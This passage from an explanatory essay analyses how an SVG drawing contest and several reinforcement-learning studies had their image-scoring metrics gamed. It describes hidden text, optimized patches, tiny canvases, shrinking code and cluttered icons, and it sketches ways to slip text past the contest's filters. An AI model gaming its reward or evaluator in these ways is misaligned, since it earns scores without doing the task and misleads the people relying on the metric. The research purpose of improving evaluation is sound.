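Unlike a caption's vector, w is the same for every drawing, so an entrant could prepare an exploit before the contest's time limit began and add it to every image, provided it still worked beside different pictures. The scoring program also does not cap the rating at 10, so an extreme enough exploit could push a above 1, and the final score would approach 1.25 × q.

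### The organizers' defenses

The scoring program distorts and filters each image before PaliGemma answers the questions and the predictor rates the image. Comments in the code describe these steps as defenses but do not specify which attack each one is meant to stop. The last column of the table is therefore an inference from what each step does.

| Step | Effect | Exploits it should disrupt |
|---|---|---|
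| Random crop | Cuts up to 11 pixels from each side, then enlarges the rest to full size | Patterns that need an exact position |
| JPEG compression, before and after the filters | Discards some fine detail | Slight differences between neighboring pixels |
| Median filter | Replaces each pixel with the middle value of a 9 by 9 neighborhood | Specks, thin scratches and small letters |
| Low-pass filter | Removes patterns that repeat more often than every 4 pixels | Fine textures |
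| Bilateral filter | Smooths areas of similar color while keeping strong edges | Faint textures inside flat areas |
| Text factor | Lowers the score when PaliGemma reads more than four characters | Captions written into the picture |

The median filter does the most to restrict shapes. It erases a straight line 4 pixels wide, which covers only 36 of the 81 pixels in a neighborhood, but a line 5 pixels wide covers 45, more than half, and survives. Jere and colleagues had found that a median filter removed the effect of their adversarial scratches on ImageNet photographs, while JPEG compression did not.

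These filters put the texture argument for stroke budgets into practice, since they remove fine patterns whatever shapes the entrant used. But the image still has room for about 1,800 squares of 9 by 9 pixels, more than the 256 curves that formed high-scoring nonsense in CLIPDraw. With three color values per square, that leaves about 5,400 numbers to adjust.

Entrants could also include the same defenses in their optimization. Xiong's project contains an implementation of the metric for evaluating drawings. An optimizer that applies the crops and filters at every step will favor exploits that survive them. CLIPDraw uses random distortions to get recognizable drawings, but an entrant seeking only a high score could use the same technique to make an exploit more likely to survive the defenses.

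### What the top five did

In *SVG Diffusion*, clarkkev, who finished fourth, divides the top five entries as follows:

| Place | Approach, according to clarkkev |
|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | Hid text in the images |
| 3rd and 5th | Optimized the aesthetic score directly |
| 4th | Did not attack the metric |

This is one competitor's short description of rival entries. It leaves out how the other entrants hid the text or raised the aesthetic score. It also gives no scores with and without the exploits, so it is unclear how many points the exploits added or whether the same entrants would have placed highly without them.

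clarkkev's own program began with a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained to make pictures in the style of vector graphics. It converted each picture into a rough SVG using hand-written rules, then refined the shapes with diffvg, a differentiable rasterizer. The image generator supplied a whole scene, so the shapes had a picture to follow, as CLIPasso's strokes follow a photograph.

Even this entry optimized a learned score, because clarkkev trained the generator with DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning), which passes gradients from a score back through an image generator to change its weights. The same weights have to work for every caption, so training has less opportunity to exploit a weakness in the score that appears in only one image. Adjusting the shapes of each drawing to raise its aesthetic score gives the optimizer much more opportunity to do so.

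The fourth-place entry outranked at least one entry that exploited the metric, and did so by making better pictures. The contest does not show that entrants had to exploit the score to rank highly, but four of the top five did so despite a strict file-size limit and several layers of filtering.

A winning drawing could show its subject and still get extra points for hidden words, much as the evolved apple did for its purple marks. The contest had no survey in which people named the subjects, so we don't know whether the winning images count as exploits. Either way, the extra points were unearned, because the metric was supposed to reward what the picture showed and how good it looked.

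### How text can help without being read out

A question-answering model might seem harder to exploit than CLIP. AIhub's *VQAScore* (2024) explains that CLIP's training can reward it for recognizing the main objects and ignoring finer details, because that is often enough to reject the wrong captions. A model trained to generate text from images has to produce the right words in the right order, so its developers suspected it would rely less on such shortcuts.

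Reading is a different kind of shortcut, because question-answering models are supposed to be able to read. If the caption is "a purple forest" and a question asks for the color of the trees, PaliGemma can answer correctly from the word "purple" in the image, even if the trees are badly drawn. Some chat models answered correctly despite Westerhoff and colleagues' misleading notes, but a hidden caption agrees with the right answers, so it creates no conflict for a model to resolve.

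The median filter makes hiding words harder. To stay legible after filtering, a letter needs strokes about 5 pixels wide, with gaps about as wide. A capital "E" has three horizontal bars and two gaps, so it must be about 25 pixels tall. At 20 pixels of width per letter, a 50-character caption would need three rows and take up nearly a quarter of the image's height. A few important words would take less space, but because they could not be tiny, they would have to be faint, disguised as part of the picture, or otherwise hard for PaliGemma to read when the program checked for text.

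The scoring code leaves an opening for this. PaliGemma answers the questions using the filtered image, but it checks for text in an unfiltered copy that has had a slightly larger random crop and light JPEG compression. The organizers may have chosen the unfiltered copy so that small writing would not disappear before the check. But an entrant could draw thin lines across large letters to make them hard to read in that copy. The median filter, meant as a defense, would then erase the lines and leave the letters in the image used for the questions.

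The penalty also counts only the characters in PaliGemma's answer, which may not include all the text that the model can use. If a bold ring elsewhere in the picture made it answer "O" and stop, the drawing would keep its full score, even if fainter words still influenced the answers to the questions. Both methods seem possible from the scoring code, but clarkkev does not say in the account whether the winners used either.

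*RULER* (2026) instructs a vision-language model to judge whether the main concept is clear "without relying on readable text labels". This covers short labels that the contest would have allowed, but it depends on the model noticing the text and following the instruction. It does little to stop words from affecting the model's judgment without appearing in its explanation.

*SVGEval* (2026) gives its scoring model the SVG code as well as the finished image. The code can reveal shapes that are nearly invisible in the image, such as pale paths on a pale background. But *SVGEval* uses the code to find drawing faults such as unclosed outlines and strange coordinates, and recognizing letters from lists of coordinates is harder.

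### How many shapes fit in 10,000 bytes

A stroke budget counts every stroke equally, but under a byte limit, strokes that specify color, opacity or precise coordinates use more of the limit because they take more text to describe. One character of SVG code usually takes one byte.

A triangle like those in Tian and Ha's program can look like this:

`<path d="M120 145L200 310L135 280" fill="#a03cf0" opacity=".1"/>`

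The numbers after "M" and "L" are the coordinates of the triangle's corners, and the rest sets the color and opacity. The line takes 64 bytes. The opening and closing lines of the file take another 68, so about 155 triangles fit within the 10,000-byte limit.

Black strokes take far fewer bytes, because one instruction can set the color and width for all of them. Each curve then needs only its four control points, or 32 bytes. The table shows the same calculation for the encodings from earlier cases, with coordinates rounded to whole pixels.

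| Shape | Bytes per shape | Shapes in 10,000 bytes | Adjustable numbers | Bytes for a smaller budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent colored triangle | 64 | About 155 | About 1,550 | 3,300 for 50 triangles |
| Colored curve with its own width and opacity | 91 | About 110 | About 1,430 | 1,500 for 16 curves |
| Black curve of fixed width | 32 | About 310 | About 2,480 | 640 for 16 curves |
| Straight black line | 16 | About 620 | About 2,480 | 430 for 20 lines |

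These are rough estimates. A coarser grid would shorten the coordinates and allow more shapes, while decimal places would allow fewer. If the approved list includes instructions that repeat a shape, a short file can also display far more shapes than it describes individually.

The 10,000-byte limit is fairly tight compared with the size of ordinary vector graphics. The 2.2 million SVG files that Zini, Frigieri and colleagues collected in *vHector and HeisenVec* average about 24,000 characters. An SVG traced automatically from a detailed picture can contain thousands of small curves, so contestants had to simplify it heavily. But the limit is loose compared with the budgets in the other cases. It allows about three times as many triangles as most of Tian and Ha's pictures contain, and nearly 20 times as many black curves as a 16-stroke CLIPasso sketch.

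A byte limit also discourages precise coordinates. Adding one decimal place to a coordinate usually takes two bytes, or 16 bytes for a curve with four control points, which makes the code for a black curve 50% longer. Entrants who rounded to whole pixels could not make very small adjustments, which might have weakened exploits that depend on exact positions. Rounding would do little against exploits that use large letters or blocks of color.

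### Room for a picture and an exploit

An average caption can be drawn as text easily within the 10,000-byte limit. It has about 42 letters, not counting spaces. At three straight lines per letter, it needs 126 lines, or about 2,000 bytes. The remaining 8,000 bytes could hold more than 120 transparent triangles, compared with the 50 that Tian and Ha usually use.

An optimized patch would fit too. A grid of 64 colored squares in one corner, each 9 pixels wide, would cover 3.5% of the image and survive the median filter with only its corners damaged. Written compactly, with a choice of 4,096 colors for each square, it would take about 2,200 bytes. It would have 192 adjustable color values, more than the 128 numbers in a 16-stroke CLIPasso sketch. This calculation shows only that there was space for such a patch, not how far one could raise the aesthetic score or whether the third- and fifth-place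 entrants used one.

Such an exploit leaves the picture with less detail, but this may hardly matter. In Vinker and colleagues' survey, going beyond 16 strokes barely improved recognition. The contest's scenes were more complicated than single animals, so they probably needed more shapes. But once a drawing shows its main subjects, using the last 2,000 bytes for hidden text may raise the score much more than adding another 30 triangles.

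A much tighter limit would change this trade-off. At 640 bytes, enough for 16 black curves, the 64-square patch would not fit. The word "YETI" still would, because its nine straight lines take only 144 bytes. An optimizer could use those bytes either for the word or for four or five more curves of the yeti. If the word raised the score more than the curves did, the tighter limit would favor the exploit, because it would leave less room for a convincing drawing.

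The contest used only the 10,000-byte limit, so its results can't show where this balance lies. To find out, the organizers could use the same metric to score entries made under limits of 10,000, 3,000 and 600 bytes, and ask people to name the subject of each image. They would also need to remove any hidden text and optimized patches, then score the images again. The drop in score at each limit would measure how much these exploits had added.

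## Language models trained to write vector graphics for an image-text score

An SVG is text, so a language model can write one directly. Several research groups now train models to do this with reinforcement learning. A program renders the model's code, a scorer rates the picture, and training makes the model more likely to write code that scores well. Unlike CLIPDraw, which adjusts a single drawing to fit a caption, this training adjusts the model's weights, so the model can then draw for any caption.

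None of these systems has a stroke budget, though one penalizes long code. Their models instead start with a prior, the patterns they learned from code that people wrote. This prior might keep drawings legible in cases where a stroke budget does not.

### How the training works

A language model writes one token (a short piece of text) at a time and picks each at random from the probabilities it has learned. Gradients cannot run back through these random picks as they do through CLIPDraw's rasterizer, so the training relies on the scores of finished drawings. The usual method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization):

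1. The model writes several SVG files for the same caption.
2. A program renders each file and calculates its reward, R.
3. The program compares each reward with the others in the group: A = (R − mean) / standard deviation.
4. It makes the tokens in files with a positive A more likely and those in files with a negative A less likely, and limits how far the probabilities can move in one step.

Rewards of 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62 give values of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the same as rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Tiny differences in score can therefore have a large effect on the model, which matters because CLIP scores lie close together.

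### Training a small model on SigLIP scores

In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters. Their reward is

R = f × (r_text + λ × r_image), where r_text = ½ × (cos(v, c) + 1)

Here v is the picture's vector and c is the caption's vector, both from an image-text model such as CLIP or SigLIP. The second term, r_image, compares the picture with a reference image when there is one. Adding this term barely changed how well the drawings matched their captions, so the main results use r_text alone, with SigLIP as the scorer.

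The factor f is 1 if the response passes a format check and 0 if it fails. To pass, the response must have its reasoning and code in the right places, and the code must render without errors and contain no SVG tags for displaying text.

The training set had 95,026 captions, half for photographs and half for vector illustrations. The main results come from 750 training steps of 128 captions each, or about one pass through the set. The model therefore had little chance to find a separate trick for each caption, unlike Gupta and colleagues' program, which ran a new search for each canvas. A shortcut has to work for many captions to raise the score in this kind of training.

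| Measure | Before training | After training | Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 0.184 | 0.272 | 0.284 |
| Questions about the picture answered correctly | 32.5% | 59.6% | 58.4% |
| Human preference as predicted by a model | 0.125 | 0.164 | 0.181 |
| Attributes, positions and counts, out of 100 | 8.8 | 60.8 | 84.8 |

None of these measures is the SigLIP score that the training raised, so the gains don't depend on a quirk of SigLIP alone. CLIP is closely related to SigLIP, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, judged the results in the last row. Chen and colleagues did not ask people what the drawings showed, and even their preference figure comes from a model.

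### More shapes and longer code

Chen and colleagues report that the number of shapes and the length of the code both rose steadily during training. At step 30, the model drew a motorcycle in four parts, with a plain rectangle for the body. By step 900, it used eight parts, including hubs, a headlight and a red tail light. The model also began to add details that weren't in the caption, such as sprinkles on a cake, and often labeled them "optional" in its code comments.

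Although the model had no stroke limit, its drawings stayed compact. Over training, they averaged about 22 shapes each: 8.1 rectangles, 5.6 circles, 3.8 lines, 3.5 ellipses and very few polygons or free paths. Each drawing therefore had roughly 150 adjustable numbers for position, size and color, about as many as a 16-stroke CLIPasso sketch. This makes it hard to tell whether the drawings are readable because of what the model had learned or because they contain so few shapes.

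The score for drawing the right number of objects rose from 8.6 at step 30 to 60.0 at step 360, then fell to 53.8 by step 900, while the overall score for attributes, positions and counts rose slightly from 58.6 to 61.7. The added details may have introduced extra objects, and the reward may also have done little to encourage correct counts. In *SVG-Score*, Cipriano, Zini and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers in captions for 200 vector graphics and found that CLIP's score hardly changed. The score also changed little when positions were reversed and only slightly more when colors were wrong. They tested CLIP and not SigLIP, but the two are trained on similar matching tasks.

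Models trained on CLIP scores tended to use plain reds and blues, while those trained on SigLIP scores tended to use muted tones. Chen and colleagues also noticed that the model often drew objects larger than the canvas, so the renderer cut off the excess. These tendencies aren't exploits, because they don't make the drawings illegible.

The only exploit they discuss is writing the caption into the picture, which they tried to prevent by banning text tags and removing text-related examples from the training data. A model could still build letters out of lines or rectangles, and they don't report checking for this. The drawings averaged fewer than four lines and one path each, so most probably had too few of these to spell out a caption.

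### Three exploits and their fixes

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues describe what went wrong more fully in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025). They trained some models to redraw a given picture and others to draw from a caption.

| Exploit | Why it raised the reward | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring a canvas of 1 by 1 units | The program shrank the target picture to match, which erased most differences | Render at the target's own size |
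| Writing shorter and shorter code | The length reward did not penalize code that was too short | Give length a small weight at first and raise it gradually |
| Displaying the caption as text | CLIP matches written words with the caption | Delete text elements before rendering and add a second judge |

All three work for almost any input, as expected when training changes a general drawing policy. They also need very little code. The small canvas takes only a few characters and the caption takes a single text element, so a limit on the number of shapes would not prevent either.

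The length reward caused the second exploit by itself. For code of L tokens and an original file of L₀ tokens, it is

R_length = 1 − [max(0, L − L₀/2) / L₀]²

with a minimum of −1. If the original has 1,000 tokens, the model gets 0.75 for matching that length, 0 for writing 1,500 tokens and the full 1 for writing 500. Anything shorter also gets 1. During training, some models wrote less and less until their output became unusable. Rodriguez and colleagues tried giving −1 to code below half the original length, but found the gradual weighting more stable. A limit that acts as a reward becomes one more thing for the optimizer to exploit, which a fixed stroke budget avoids.

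After they fixed these problems, reinforcement learning made the code both shorter and more accurate. Before it, their 7-billion-parameter model wrote about 2,800 more tokens than the original files contained, partly because it got stuck repeating commands. Afterwards the excess was about 250 tokens, and the average pixel error had fallen from 8.60 to 4.01. The shorter code can't be attributed to the length reward alone, because endless repetition also lowers the other rewards and the program capped the length of each response. No published run removes only the length reward.

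Rodriguez and colleagues found CLIP rewards ineffective for drawing from captions, which they attributed to the difference between simple vector drawings and the images CLIP learned from. They instead used a vision-language model to check whether the drawing fits the description. Chen and colleagues got clear improvements from CLIP, but smaller ones than from SigLIP. With CLIP, 54.5% to 57.1% of questions were answered correctly, depending on the CLIP version. Different starting models and captions may explain why the two groups' results differ.

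With the vision-language reward, the trained model's accuracy rating on captions of photographs rose from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5, while its CLIP score rose only from 0.225 to 0.244. The judge that gave the rating belongs to the same Qwen family as the model that supplied the reward, so the two may share a weakness that makes the rating less reliable.

### One starting model, four outcomes

*RULER* isolates the effect of the reward best, because it trained the same language model, Qwen3-8B, and changed only the reward. One version's reward combined CLIP, an aesthetic rating and a prediction of human preference. In two others, a vision-language model graded each drawing against a checklist. One used the same checklist for every caption, and the other used a checklist written for each caption. The results below are for icons, and the checklist grade comes from a different model, GPT-5-mini, using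 a general checklist.

| Reward | CLIP score | Aesthetic rating | Checklist grade | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.266 | 4.42 | 0.395 | 300 |
| CLIP, aesthetics and predicted preference | 0.232 | 6.21 | 0.262 | 6,300 |
| General checklist | 0.266 | 4.79 | 0.591 | 300 |
| Checklist for each caption | 0.269 | 4.87 | 0.683 | 700 |

With the combined reward, the model filled its icons with dense, overlapping strokes and repeated decoration. This sharply raised the aesthetic rating, which was the easiest part of the reward to raise, but made the icons match their captions less well. The CLIP score fell even though it was also part of the reward.

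On a second set of captions, for illustrations, the same reward pushed the aesthetic rating even higher, to 6.70. The CLIP score also fell, from 0.244 to 0.196, though the checklist grade rose slightly, from 0.432 to 0.464. These files averaged only 700 tokens, enough for perhaps 14 to 20 simple shapes at 35 to 50 tokens each, so a limit of 20 shapes would have left most of the inflated rating in place.

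Models can exploit checklists too. When the researchers replaced the main checklist with a stricter one that focused on structure, the model increasingly wrote the requested word into its pictures as a label, despite a penalty for text. The grade on illustrations dropped to 0.536, compared with 0.693 for the main version. The penalty may have been too small. It had a weight of 2, while most items in the main checklist have a weight of 5. If the five items in the stricter version also weigh 5 each, a blatant label lowers the grade by at most 2/25, or 0.08. A label that raises two items by 0.25 each adds 0.10, so writing the word still increases the grade overall. Chen and colleagues avoid this trade-off by giving zero reward for any text tag.

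### Human ratings beside the scores

Two of these projects asked people to rate vector drawings and compared the ratings with automatic scores. For *RULER*, ten people rated the overall quality of 900 drawings by three language models. Cipriano and colleagues collected 12,957 ratings of how well a graphic matches a caption and set aside 2,374 of them for testing. The table shows rank correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

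| Scorer | Overall quality (*RULER*) | Match with caption (*SVG-Score*) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.55 | 0.43 to 0.57, depending on the version |
| Aesthetic rating | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Vision-language model | 0.79 | 0.68, or 0.75 after training on human ratings |

An aesthetic rating barely measures whether a picture fits its caption, which explains the gap between 0.61 and 0.17. But the 0.61 would have been a poor predictor of how well the rating works as a reward, because it came from 900 drawings that nobody had optimized to raise the rating. Once training did so, the rating rose while the icons got worse. The higher correlation for vision-language models also comes from unoptimized drawings, so it doesn't guarantee that those models are safe to use as rewards either.

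People also compared drawings side by side without knowing which program had made them. Excluding ties, they preferred drawings from the model trained with a checklist for each caption to those from the untrained model 89.7% of the time. The trained model was nearly even with *VectorFusion*, with 73 wins and 64 losses, although *VectorFusion* had clearly higher CLIP scores, 0.313 to 0.249 on illustrations and 0.309 to 0.269 on icons. The raters saw the caption, so these preferences don't measure legibility.

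Cipriano and colleagues used their ratings to retrain three sizes of CLIP and a vision-language judge, then scored drawings for 1,616 new captions. The judge's scale runs from 1 to 5.

| Program | Retrained CLIP B/32 | Retrained CLIP L/14 | Retrained CLIP H/14 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDraw | 0.318 | 0.183 | 0.187 | 1.33 |
| *VectorFusion* | 0.279 | 0.209 | 0.220 | 2.09 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.367 | 0.311 | 0.306 | 3.61 |
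| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.384 | 0.329 | 0.319 | 3.99 |

CLIPDraw beats *VectorFusion* under B/32 but loses to it under both larger models. B/32 is probably closest to the model that CLIPDraw optimizes, so this looks like an exploit specific to one scorer that still worked after the scorer was retrained on vector graphics and human ratings. In the *VectorFusion* paper's comparison, CLIPDraw kept its lead under ordinary L/14 and H/14 models. On the hardest captions, CLIPDraw ranked second among all the programs under B/32, while the judge gave it 1.28. No person rated these drawings, so the evidence against them comes from a judge whose ratings have agreed well with people's elsewhere.

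### Whether the learned prior keeps drawings legible

Learning how people write SVG code helps a model find good drawings. Rodriguez and colleagues tested this by having a general-purpose model redraw pictures. Reinforcement learning alone cut the model's pixel error from 23.10 to 14.23, imitating 1.7 million SVG files from GitHub cut it to 8.60, and doing both cut it to 4.42. But the reward compared each drawing with a target picture, which leaves a model much less to exploit than a caption does. The test therefore doesn't show whether imitating SVG files stops a model from getting high scores with meaningless images.

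Imitation doesn't guarantee a good match with the caption either. *InternSVG* learned from about 16 million examples, some of them from public collections of icons and clip art. Its code almost always renders, but Cipriano and colleagues' judge gave its drawings an average score of only 1.73, between the scores for CLIPDraw and *VectorFusion*. The commercial models did far better without a search for each drawing, though their training methods are not public.

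The comparison in *RULER* is the strongest evidence against relying on the prior. All four versions began with the same knowledge of SVG code, yet one ended up drawing cluttered icons. It differed from the others in its reward.

Training can also lead a model to routinely produce drawings that it would almost never have produced earlier in training. Chen and colleagues estimated how many drawings an early version of their model would have to make for its best SigLIP score to match a later version's. Extrapolating from smaller samples, they arrived at between one million and 100 million.

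One way to hold a model closer to its prior is to penalize it for changing. The training then maximizes

average reward − β × D(new model, starting model)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved and β sets the strength of the penalty. Chen and colleagues, Rodriguez and colleagues and the *RULER* team all trained without this term, so the prior gave their models a starting point but no lasting restraint. Rodriguez and colleagues had tried the term and found that the reward leveled off early with it and kept improving without it.

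*VFIG* (2026), a system that converts figures into SVG code, keeps the penalty and states that one of its purposes is to prevent exploits. The early leveling-off that Rodriguez and colleagues saw as a drawback could be an advantage when the scorer is easy to fool, because a higher reward does not always mean a better drawing. They measured the effect only for redrawing pictures, where the reward is fairly reliable, and not for drawing from captions, where their model had learned to write the caption instead of drawing it.
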